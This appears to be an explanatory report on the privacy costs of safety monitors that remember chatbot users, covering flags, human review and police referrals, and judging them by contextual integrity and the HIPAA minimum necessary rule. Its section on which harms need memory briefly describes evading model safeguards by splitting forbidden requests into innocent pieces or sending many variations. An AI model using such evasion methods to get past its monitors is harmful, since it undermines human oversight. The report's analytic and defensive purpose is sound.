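# Privacy costs of stateful and personalized AI safety monitoring

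## How safety monitors that remember users work

A safety monitor is software that checks what people send to an AI system, and what the system sends back, for signs of danger, such as a planned attack, a fraud, an attempt to make a weapon, or a user close to suicide. Companies that offer chatbots run monitors on their own services. The simplest kind, a stateless monitor, assesses each request or conversation alone and keeps no record of it. A stateful monitor stores information from earlier messages, conversations or accounts and uses it in later assessments. This information can range from a full transcript to a count of past warnings.

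Safety monitors keep information about users because some harms are visible only across several messages, sessions or accounts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a message can look harmless while the pattern across a user's conversations does not. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Both companies are describing their own practice, but their reasoning is easy to check with an example.

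Suppose a service has one million weekly users, of whom 100 intend serious harm to someone. The base rate, meaning the share of users who pose the harm, is then one in 10,000. One user writes on Monday about being angry with a former colleague and on Thursday asks how to find out where someone parks. Many people complain about colleagues, and there are innocent reasons to look for a parked car. Together, the two messages could be the start of stalking or research for a crime novel, and the text alone is not enough to tell which.

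### From a message to a referral

Automated tools check a message first. OpenAI lists classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. A monitor can combine the results into a risk score, a number that summarizes the evidence of danger it has gathered about a user. When the score reaches a set threshold, the monitor raises a flag, which signals that a message, conversation or account needs attention.

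The system can then respond without human involvement. The mildest response is to change the answer. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training ChatGPT to calm the exchange, withhold harmful details or steer towards something safer when the context looks concerning. In products that other companies build on its models, OpenAI may hold back a reply while it runs extra checks, and the user sees only a delay. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports a harsher automatic step, a new feature that lets ChatGPT end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence. After several such endings, OpenAI may pause the account.

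Other flags go to people. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the content that set off the flag, the conversation around it and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". They can dismiss the case, pass it up for closer review, or find that the user broke the rules. This affects privacy because reviewers can study past behaviour only if the company has kept a record of it. A service may therefore be stateful at the review stage even if its classifiers retain nothing.

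If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI bans the user. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and the user can appeal. Anthropic reports in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. A little over a tenth of appeals succeeded, which shows that wrong bans happen. These figures don't give an error rate, because most banned users never appealed and the total covers every kind of breach, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve.

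The last step is a referral, a report that the provider makes on its own initiative to police or another outside body. OpenAI first investigates the case in more depth using structured criteria, and it notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The criteria deliberately do not require the user to have named a target, a method and a time. In rare cases of acute distress, OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, but they cannot read the chats.

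OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier quarter for comparison and no count of arrests or charges, so the number alone is weak evidence of how well the system works. In its own support, OpenAI cited the case of a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he planned to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over the man's queries without ChatGPT's replies. Whatever the truth of this case, what a record omits can matter as much as what it contains once it leaves the company. Anthropic has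 also reported a user. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

Based on only the Monday and Thursday messages, changing the chatbot's answer looks proportionate. It could decline to help trace a particular person's car but still discuss how such a scene might go in a novel. If the messages were escalated to a reviewer, the reviewer might open both chats, find a draft chapter in a third, and close the case, and the novelist might never learn that anyone had read them.

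### Four spans of memory

Monitors differ in how much content they analyze together. The narrowest check one message at a time, which is enough to detect some harms. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child-exploitation reports. Of these, 12,614 came from hash-matching, which requires a list of known images but no user history.

The next span is a single conversation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, describes tests that use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the risk but the whole exchange does. Reading the whole conversation takes little extra storage, since a chatbot already needs the earlier turns to reply sensibly. A monitor that reads a whole conversation and then discards it still counts as stateless. If the angry user came back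 to the same chat thread on Thursday, such a monitor would see both messages.

But people often open a new chat, and then only a monitor that covers all of an account's conversations can connect what a user wrote on Monday with what they wrote on Thursday. OpenAI says a later conversation can look benign without the earlier one, so it carries short safety notes from chat to chat. A monitor can also work with a smaller record, of little more than who made high-risk requests and when. For example, OpenAI sorts requests by risk level for organisations that use its models through a programming interface. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model.

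The monitors with the widest span track activity across several accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned a cluster of accounts promoting a self-described expert community based in Israel. A campaign like that is hard to recognise from any one account. Other attacks rely on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each failed attempt looks minor, and the attacker can spread them out.

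To read across conversations or accounts, a monitor must link them, which means treating them as belonging to the same person or group. The link can be a login or a code. OpenAI, for example, asks developers to attach a stable identifier for each of their users and recommends making it by hashing an email address or internal ID. Hashing turns the same input into the same scrambled string every time, so OpenAI can tell that a person has returned without learning their name. The identifier also lets OpenAI block one person instead of the developer's whole organisation. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a block based on a mistaken link or judgement could remain in place.

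A monitor can make two kinds of mistakes when linking activity to a person. It can treat one person with two accounts as two people, and so fail to connect Monday's anger with Thursday's question. It can also treat two people who share an account as one, and might attribute a teenager's anger to a parent who was planning a surprise party in a car park. Account theft is a more serious version of this second mistake, because the account's owner did not send the traffic. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. It argues that this is a reason to monitor traffic over time, because a monitor can detect a change in an account's behavior only if it has some record of how the account is normally used.

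### The monitor's memory and the chatbot's memory

Many chatbots also remember users to make their answers more personal. This product memory might include that someone is vegetarian or looking for work. Axios found in *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* that many services let users see what is stored and delete particular memories, sometimes by asking the chatbot to forget them.

A safety monitor's memory is meant to detect danger, so it is harder to give users control over it than over memory used for personalization. Users who could erase the record could easily evade the monitor, but innocent users can't correct a record that nobody outside the company can see. OpenAI describes its safety notes as narrow, temporary and not meant for general personalization. Both kinds of memory draw on the same conversations, though. A user's complaint about a former job could be stored in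 product memory as "left last job after a conflict", which is useful for career advice, and in the monitor's memory as a sign of a grievance.

Companies usually store users' chats before they add a stateful monitor, so how much the monitor adds to the intrusion depends on what the company was already doing. Researchers led by Jennifer King at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six large US companies and found that all six train their models on users' chats by default (Stanford HAI, *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, 2025). Some keep the chats indefinitely, and some let staff read them for training. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models. This changed nothing for people on its consumer plans, whose chats it already kept, but the storage was new for organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does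 not keep prompts or answers once it has processed a request. When a company already holds a consumer's chats, a stateful monitor adds to the intrusion mainly by linking them and reading them for signs of danger.

### Common and personal thresholds

A monitor with a common threshold requires the same amount of evidence for every user, while a personal threshold varies with the information the system has or infers about the individual. OpenAI announced changes of both kinds in October 2026. ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. It would also withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers specifically, including, as Constantin noted, those with "no sign of violent intent".

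OpenAI often has to predict whether a user is a teenager from signals such as behaviour. It keeps checking new signals and reclassifies the account if the prediction changes. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can confirm their age through Persona, an outside verification company, but this requires disclosing more personal information.

Providers can also tighten the limits for users they suspect. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to the model's system card. Limits can also loosen. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI warns that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and it offers reviewed applicants a separate programme with different access. Most of these examples change the point at which a model refuses, which is a separate setting from the point at which a monitor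 flags a person, but both settings raise the same fairness problem. If an earlier message lowers the threshold for a later one, the user faces a stricter test because of something they wrote. A prediction about the user, such as their age, can impose that stricter test on someone who has done nothing wrong. Loosening the limits for particular groups, such as novelists, is also difficult because anyone can claim to belong to them.

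### What the memory costs in privacy

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that monitoring each query touches users' privacy directly, in a way that monitoring the training of a model does not, and that the law on it lags behind the technology. Six costs recur:

- Staff may read things that the user expected only a machine to process, and confidentiality rules limit that exposure without removing it.
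- Thieves may break in, and a file of a person's most alarming remarks is a better tool for blackmail than the same remarks scattered through years of chat.
- Police and courts can demand whatever the company holds, which is a different matter from a referral because the company does not choose the occasion.
- The company may reuse the records for other purposes, such as training or advertising; Meta, according to Axios, already claims the right to personalize ads from conversations with its chatbot, apart from certain sensitive topics.
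- The system may infer something false or something nobody meant to reveal, as in King's scenario at Stanford HAI, where a request for low-sugar recipes marks a user as medically vulnerable and the label travels on towards advertisers and perhaps an insurer.
- People who suspect that a monitor remembers them may censor themselves, and the angry user who stops talking about the anger also loses whatever chance there was of calming down.

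In the example service, 999,900 of the million weekly users bear these costs without ever having posed the danger.

### The order of the decisions

Anyone designing or judging such a monitor needs a standard before considering its settings. Two available standards are contextual integrity, a theory from the philosophy of privacy that information should flow by the norms of the setting where people shared it, and the minimum necessary rule of US health-privacy law, which limits the use of data to what the purpose reasonably needs. The next step is to decide which harms require memory and how widely to link data for each. Those choices largely determine what the monitor has to store, so they come before decisions about how long to keep the data, who should hold it and who may read it. Rules for telling police, parents or other outsiders come after that, because they determine how much a mistaken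 flag can hurt someone. The alert threshold depends on all of these decisions. If it varies from person to person, the designer must also check whether the variation treats people fairly.

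## Two tests of a data flow: contextual integrity and minimum necessary

What a user tells a chatbot about a former colleague can end up in a classifier, a stored note, a reviewer's queue or a police file. Contextual integrity is a way to judge whether the information should go to each of those places, and the minimum necessary rule governs how much of it should go. A company that monitors its users needs both tests because it can send a small amount of data to someone who should get none, or far too much to the right person.

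### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. If privacy means secrecy, it is hard to object to a street camera, because anyone can already see the people it films. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that every social setting has its own norms for information, and that surveillance can break them even in public. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in a setting. In medicine, for example, it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Norms of distribution cover where the information may go next. The *Privacy* section of the textbook *Bit by Bit* points out that many people would not mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but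 would be unhappy if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, turned this idea into a procedure, which Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, restates and amends. The analyst begins by describing a flow of information with five parameters:

- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about
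- the sender
- the recipient
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidence, sale or legal duty

The description has to give all five parameters, with people identified by role (doctor, teacher, police officer), or it is too vague to judge. "The company shares chats" could describe an auditor reading them in confidence or a data broker buying them. Listing all five also reveals changes that are easy to miss. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change the transmission principle, because people can look back at a passer-by but cannot see who is behind a camera. She is answering defenders of the cameras, who say that passers-by could see the same people anyway. She also argues that ten people who each glance at someone's shopping cart on ten occasions are not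 equivalent, for privacy, to one party that records and stores its contents. By the same reasoning, a monitor that stores ten conversations is not equivalent to ten separate checks of one conversation each.

The analyst then compares the flow with the settled norms of the setting. A mismatch counts as a violation on its face, as when a priest reveals a confession. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the settled norm because it probably reflects a compromise among people with different interests. In the second step of the theory, the analyst considers whether to overturn that presumption by asking who gains and loses from the new flow, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom of speech, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

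Nissenbaum thinks the question about purposes is the one most often missing from privacy debates. Medical confidentiality spares patients embarrassment and discrimination. It also makes medicine work, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which puts their own health and other people's at risk. The same reasoning can justify a doctor telling public health officials about a patient's infectious disease, even if the patient objects.

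### The running example, flow by flow

The table applies the first step to the user who complained about a colleague on Monday and asked on Thursday how to find out where someone parks. The last column is a judgement about what users probably expect, and there is little evidence for such judgements.

| Sender and recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle | Fit with expectations |
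|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | User and former colleague | Monday's complaint | The user volunteers it to get a reply | Good for the user; the colleague had no say |
| Chatbot to stateless classifier | User and colleague | The same complaint | Automatic check, with nothing kept | Fairly good if the company discloses the check; email users already live with spam filters |
| Monday's stored note to Thursday's classifier | User and colleague | A grievance, plus a question about parking | The company keeps and combines the messages without asking again | Doubtful; a new chat looks like a fresh start |
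| Classifier to human reviewer | User and colleague | Both chats and a risk score | In confidence, after a flag | Poor where users think that only a machine reads their chats |
| Company to police | User and colleague | Identity, excerpts and a suspicion of violence | Without consent, on the company's own judgement | A breach on its face, like the priest's |

The information type changes further down the table. The user supplied a complaint and a question, but the police receive a suspicion that the company inferred. Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold raw data does not automatically cover what a company can infer from it. Shoppers may accept that Target keeps their purchase history and still be shocked that the retailer can infer from it that they are pregnant. On her account, the inferred fact needs its own norm, and there may also be a case for tighter limits on the raw data, now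 that purchases of vitamins and toiletries reveal so much. A company therefore can't defend a label such as "possible stalker" just by showing that it held both messages legitimately.

The second step can justify some of these flows. If the user does intend to hurt the colleague, linking Monday's chat to Thursday's could greatly benefit the colleague. But the monitor would also link the chats of many users who intend no harm. People go to chatbots for advice, company and help with writing, and a monitor that frightens them into silence undermines those purposes, much as a hospital that leaks patient records undermines medical care. Novelists also have an interest in exploring violence without becoming suspects. On balance, an automatic check of a narrow stored note looks easier to defend than having a person read whole chats. A police referral needs much stronger grounds than either, because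 a mistaken one can deprive an innocent user of their liberty.

### Whether chatbots have norms to break

Contextual integrity assumes that there are norms to compare a data flow with. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that the theory fails for technologies that disrupt social life so deeply that the old norms no longer apply and new ones have not yet formed.

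An analyst in that position usually borrows norms from a similar setting. Nissenbaum did so when she judged the logging of web searches by the standards of libraries, which keep borrowers' records strictly confidential. Prégent objects that, on Nissenbaum's own account, norms get their authority from the setting where they developed, so they lose it when an analyst applies them elsewhere. An analyst could also abuse the choice of comparison. Newspapers and television news are also public sources of information, but they operate on open access. Search logging might not count as a breach under their norms, and the analysis would then stop before its second step. Even an analyst who chose libraries could, after the September 11 attacks, have preferred the USA Patriot Act, which gave the government access to borrowing records, to the librarians' own code.

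Nissenbaum partly answers this in her 2019 article. She had realized that many new practices have no obvious precursor, and she concluded that an analyst can do without one by setting out the five parameters and then turning directly to interests, values and purposes. This keeps the analyst from stopping early at a convenient comparison, but it does not settle disputes about the values themselves. Prégent cites another critic, James Rule, who doubts that reasonable observers would agree on them. For instance, one observer could say that US health care exists for healing, and another that it exists for an efficient market.

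Prégent's worry about manipulation seems stronger than her claim that disruption leaves no basis for judgment. A person who asks a chatbot about a divorce wants roughly what people have always wanted when they asked someone about divorce. A designer can try several comparisons and see which conclusions hold in all of them. A therapist would remember Monday's anger and keep it confidential unless there was serious danger. A friend would remember it too, and might warn the colleague. A librarian bound by strict confidentiality would tell nobody what the user had looked up. None of the three would tell an advertiser, but they differ on warnings, so a company that cites only the comparison it likes best has made a weak case.

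### What chatbot users find acceptable

Surveys could show whether norms for chatbots are forming. The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users. Each person read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose, the topic of the chats, and whether the user had consented. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each scenario was and how much it would concern them, which produced 9,000 ratings on each scale.

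Respondents disliked nearly all the data flows they rated. The average rating was 37.6 for appropriateness, where 50 was neutral, and 67.3 for concern. Sharing data without informing the user lowered appropriateness by about four points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving in details that identified the person lowered it by two points, and failing to anonymize the chats lowered it by a little over one. Telling users about the collection without asking for consent was rated about as appropriate as asking.

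Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference. Respondents rated sharing with a government agency no worse than sharing with a hospital, and sharing to fight terrorism no worse than sharing to improve the product. This is a problem for contextual integrity, which treats the recipient as essential, and Nissenbaum cites earlier scenario studies in which people did respond to all five parameters. The estimates are precise enough to make a gap of more than three or four points between recipients unlikely. Perhaps users distrust any sharing of their chats so much that the details hardly affect their answers. The survey design may also have reduced the differences, since people are likely to skim when given thirty near-identical scenarios, and the median completion time was under 18 minutes.

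The finding about notice is the most useful one for a monitor, because a company that tells users plainly about linking and human review removes one of their objections. Anonymity helps with classifiers and some reviewers, but not with a referral, which has to identify someone. None of the scenarios described a person in immediate danger, so the survey can't show what users think of a warning that might save a life.

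The quality of consent also depends on how a company obtains it. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes how giving one of Claude's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down opted the conversation into data collection. Few users would recognise that click as a decision about privacy.

Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users’ Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, analysed about 2.5 million posts from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Only 30,240 of them, or 1.2%, dealt with security or privacy. Of these, 43.7% concerned what data the platforms collect and why, 22.5% how they use it, and 9.5% how long they keep it. The figures show what worries people enough to post about it, but not what they would accept. The low figure for retention may only mean that few users think about old chats until something goes wrong.

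### Custom, preference and law

Another long-standing objection is that contextual integrity favours established practices. Prégent reports the legal scholar Lisa Austin's argument that a theory that takes existing norms as its benchmark can't explain what is wrong with public surveillance once a society has grown used to it. This is a real danger with AI monitoring, because a company that had read everyone's chats for five years could present that practice as the norm.

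Nissenbaum accepts that her theory is conservative but denies that it must preserve existing norms. The second step applies to old norms as well as new flows, so an analyst can condemn an entrenched practice that serves no good purpose. She grants that critics may call the idea of a settled compromise naive, since practices often persist because they suit the powerful, and she hopes that careful analysis will expose such cases. Whether it does depends a good deal on who carries it out, since a company reviewing its own monitor has little reason to find its own practices unjust.

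In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) make a different complaint, that language model researchers borrow the theory's vocabulary without its substance. They examined nine works that used contextual integrity to evaluate or design language model systems. Seven specified all five parameters properly, but eight replaced the theory's idea of privacy with another, such as preventing leaks of sensitive data or complying with the law. All nine used laws, policies or people's preferences as stand-ins for norms, and none applied the second step.

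Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Preferences can also mislead. US doctors must report certain diseases, which some patients may resent even though the reports serve the purposes of medicine. The survey by Tran and colleagues measures preferences, so it is a starting point for judging police referrals. If most users disliked referrals, that would be a reason for caution, but neither majority disapproval nor majority approval would settle whether referrals are right.

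It also matters to any company considering letting a language model decide which flows are appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu report that models change their answers when researchers reword a question or reorder the options. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) tested six models, one of them in two configurations, on 105 invented documents, mostly from a clinic. The models matched the human label for a document's sensitivity 78% to 86% of the time, but matched the list of roles allowed to see it only 23% to 80% of the time. On 214 cases drawn from court decisions about health privacy, the most accurate model was right 87.8% of the time, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

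One person labelled the documents, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. Newer models may also do better on the court cases. But Thornton and colleagues argue that more capable models won't fix the main problem, because a document doesn't contain the decision about who should see it. Someone accountable has to make that decision. For monitoring, this suggests that a model can describe a chat as a possible threat, but named people at the company should write the rules about who receives it.

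### The minimum necessary rule

Nissenbaum's five parameters leave out what the recipient does with the information. The same reviewer could read the same chat to prevent an assault or to improve an advertising model. Her collaborator Anupam Datta, a computer scientist, urged her to add a parameter for use, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. The minimum necessary rule, by contrast, starts with how the information will be used.

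The rule is part of the privacy regulations under HIPAA, a 1996 US health law. Section 164.502(b) requires hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to limit the health information they use internally, disclose, or request from another covered organization to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The details are in section 164.514(d), which appears under *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

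For internal use, an organization must identify which people or groups need health information to do their jobs, which categories of information each needs, and what conditions should apply. It must then make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. A billing clerk might need the date and type of a treatment but not the therapist's notes. The organization doesn't have to review each act of access, and under guidance from HHS, the US health department, a hospital's policy may give doctors and nurses access to the whole record of a patient they are treating.

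For routine disclosures to outsiders, the organization can write a standard protocol that sets what information goes out. For any other disclosure, it must draw up criteria and review the request individually. It may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary. It may rely on a public official's statement that a request is for the minimum necessary, if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances.

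The rule has several exceptions. It doesn't apply to disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or to a provider's requests for that purpose. A doctor often can't know in advance which old detail will turn out to matter. The rule also doesn't apply when patients see their own information, when they have authorized the disclosure, when another law requires it, or when HHS needs the information to enforce the privacy regulations. (A separate provision, which permits disclosures to avert a serious threat, is not an exception to the minimum.)

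### A checklist for a monitor

A chatbot company can turn the rule into questions about its own monitor and answer them in writing:

1. **What is the purpose?** "Safety" is too broad to limit anything. "Detecting planned violence against another person" tells the company that it can ignore the user's tax questions.
2. **Who needs access?** In the running example, a violence classifier and a few trained reviewers do. The advertising and product teams don't.
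3. **Which categories does each of them need?** The classifier may need only a short note about Monday's anger. A reviewer needs the messages behind the flag and enough of the conversation to understand them. An engineer who measures error rates may need only counts.
4. **On what conditions?** A reviewer might open a chat only after a flag, and only for that case.
5. **Which disclosures are routine?** For these the company can fix the contents in advance, as it might for reports of known child-abuse images. Someone should review an unusual police request individually, against written criteria.
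6. **Does anyone need the whole history?** If so, the company should record why a shorter extract would not do.
7. **Would less data lead to the same decision?** The company can run the monitor on past cases with shorter histories or fewer linked accounts and see which decisions change.

The last question goes beyond the US rule, but a company that skips it can call data "necessary" without showing that it is. If a monitor catches the same threats with one week of notes as with a year of transcripts, the company has no good argument for the transcripts.

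### Where the health analogy fails

The most obvious difference is that the rule doesn't bind most consumer chatbots. It covers health care organizations and their business associates, a category that the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) extends to subcontractors that handle protected health information for them. The rule may well cover a chatbot that a hospital runs for its patients, but it doesn't cover the same model when someone describes symptoms to it through an ordinary consumer account. For most monitors, then, the checklist is a voluntary standard, and no regulator will check whether they meet it.

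"Reasonable" is also vague. Hospitals can use professional custom and official guidance to interpret it, but chatbot companies have little of either. These companies also define the purpose that a record must be necessary for. A company that aims to detect every possible risk can call almost any record necessary, so the checklist's strictness depends on how narrowly the company defines its purpose in answering the first question.

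A company that monitors conversations for signs of suicide could invoke the treatment exception, arguing that it is helping the user, that helpers need the full picture, and that limits on data therefore don't apply. In medicine, the exception covers licensed professionals who have duties to the patient, and it usually applies when the patient came for treatment. A user who asked for help with a novel is not the company's patient. The company may still need context, since a remark about death can mean something quite different when read with the previous ten messages. But calling the monitoring "care" should not exempt the company from justifying its use of that context as it would any other data.

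The US rule has another gap that matters for stateful monitors. It limits how an organization uses and shares information but doesn't directly restrict what a hospital collects from its own patients or how long it keeps it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further and requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) summarizes data minimization and the related principle of purpose limitation as a duty to collect, retain and disclose no more than a stated purpose requires. The regulation applies to consumer chatbots with users in the EU, covers the stored note as well as the disclosure, and has a separate principle on storage time. Like the US rule, it depends on a stated purpose. Because the data must be adequate, a company can also fail to comply by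 holding too little to treat someone fairly.

### When the tests disagree

Nissenbaum refuses to equate privacy with data minimization. Suppose the angry user's new employer says it wants a safe workplace and asks the chatbot company whether the user has ever triggered a flag for violence. A one-word answer is the smallest disclosure that would serve that purpose. It is still a serious breach of contextual integrity, because an employer is the wrong recipient for an inference from a private conversation, and people who feared such calls would stop confiding in chatbots. A hospital could not exploit this weakness in the minimum necessary rule so easily, because other parts of the HIPAA regulations determine which disclosures it may make at all. A chatbot company that borrows only the minimum necessary rule would not have those other restrictions.

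Suppose a reviewer receives only the two messages that caused the flag. This discloses little, but the messages look damning. If the reviewer could also read the third chat, which contains a draft chapter about a stalker, they would probably close the case. Reading it is a larger intrusion and a more obvious departure from expectations, because it means reading pages of unpublished fiction that the writer may have expected no one at the company to see. But the reviewer may need the whole chapter to reach the right decision, and the second step of contextual integrity can support reading it in confidence because this protects the writer from a false accusation.

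## Which harms need memory, and how widely to link it

Under the minimum necessary rule, a company must name a purpose before it can work out how much data it needs. A monitor's purpose is to catch a particular harm, and some harms take much more history to recognize than others. A company that picks one span for all of them will store too much for some and still miss others. It makes more sense to link data only across the shortest span that reveals each harm.

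### Sorting harms by span

| Harm | Shortest span that reveals it | What the provider must keep or link |
|---|---|---|
| A plainly dangerous request, such as one for help making a nerve agent | One message | Nothing |
| Escalation, such as a forbidden request broken into innocent-looking pieces | One conversation | Nothing once the chat ends |
| Warning signs spread over days, such as Monday's anger and Thursday's question about parking | One account | Something from the earlier chats |
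| Stolen credentials | One account | A record of how the owner normally uses the account |
| A campaign run through many accounts | Several accounts | Signals that connect the accounts |

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define harm that builds up over a conversation by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks a rule, every message scores below the threshold on its own, and a score that uses the history reaches its threshold. The same conditions can be applied to days or accounts instead of messages. The third condition, which is easy to forget, is not met when a user plans an attack but never mentions it to the chatbot. No history contains a sign of the attack, so keeping more of the user's messages would not help detect it.

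Escalation within a conversation is a problem for chatbots. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones (THE Journal, *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*, 2025). A monitor that reads the whole conversation may therefore help most in long conversations, where the chatbot's own training is weakest.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examines 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations for features that could harm a user psychologically, such as encouraging emotional attachment. After one reply that did so, the next was about seven times as likely as an average reply to do it again. A single detection is weak evidence of harm, and a run of them is stronger. But because detections cluster, five in a row are not independent evidence, and a monitor that adds them up as if they were will overstate the danger.

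Context can also show that an alarming message is harmless. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes about dying and suicide in a group chat, where a friend's reply makes clear that they have just lost a game. In the paper's tests, though, context helped only modestly. The researchers tested models on extracts from Chinese Telegram groups about suicide, using the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of true cases caught) on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-5 saw only the suspicious message, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.69. One model, GLM-5.1, did slightly better without the context. Nearly half of these extracts were high-risk, so context might matter more in ordinary chats, where most alarming remarks are harmless.

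OpenAI uses short safety notes to catch warning signs spread over days. It asked mental health experts how much earlier context the notes should draw on, and in its own tests, answers were safer after the change.

Detecting the use of stolen credentials requires a different kind of record, one that shows roughly when the owner uses the account, how heavily and for what sort of task. It doesn't require the content of conversations, such as a complaint about a colleague. Detecting a campaign spread across several accounts requires comparing accounts, nearly all of which belong to people who have no connection to one another.

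### A test for whether memory is needed

A company can test whether a monitor needs memory by running two versions on the same past cases, one with the user's history and one without. The cases should include harmless ones that resemble the harmful ones, such as novelists' drafts. The company sets the thresholds so that both versions have the same false positive rate, then counts how many harmful cases each catches. It should link more history only if the additional harmful cases caught justify the added data.

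The false positive rates have to match because any monitor can catch more by flagging more. An extreme case comes from eRisk, a research competition in spotting mental health risks from online posts. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, report that several entries caught all 102 depressed users, typically after one or two posts. However, 11% of the users they flagged were depressed, about the same share as in the whole test group, so these entries had in effect flagged everyone.

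The following figures are invented. They use the earlier example of a service with one million weekly users, 100 of whom intend serious harm. Each monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| What the monitor reads | Harmful users caught, out of 100 | Harmless users flagged | Data kept for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 30 | 1,000 | None |
| Each whole conversation | 55 | 1,000 | None after the chat ends |
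| One account over a week | 70 | 1,000 | A week of notes on every user |
| One account over a year | 72 | 1,000 | A year of notes on every user |
| Linked accounts over a week | 75 | 1,000 | A week of notes, plus data for matching accounts |

Reading whole conversations nearly doubles the number of people caught and stores nothing afterward, so it is an easy choice. Keeping a week of notes catches 15 more people but requires a file on each of a million users. That may well be worth it for planned violence and probably isn't for spam. Keeping notes for a year instead of a week catches two more people, but the company would hold about 52 times as much data, and with only 100 harmful cases in the test, a difference of two could easily be chance.

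Suppose instead that a vendor advertises a one-week monitor that catches 70 harmful users, compared with 55 for the conversation monitor, but also flags 3,000 harmless users, compared with 1,000. If the company lowered the conversation monitor's threshold until that monitor also flagged 3,000 harmless users, it might catch 68 harmful ones. Memory would then account for two of the 15 extra catches, and the lower threshold for the other 13.

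The company should also count false flags per user over the same period, because per-message and per-user error rates are not directly comparable. If a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week has about a 5% chance of a wrong flag that week, compared with 0.1% under a monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless users a week.

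Test cases can mislead. Mishra and colleagues examined CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, and found that every harmful one contained three user messages and every harmless one contained a single message. A program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly. Their own benchmark pairs each harmful conversation with a harmless one of the same length on a matching topic. Conversations written by a model can also mislead. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly when a model had written them, but it scored 0.695 on attacks written by people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

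### Catching more, at the wrong moment

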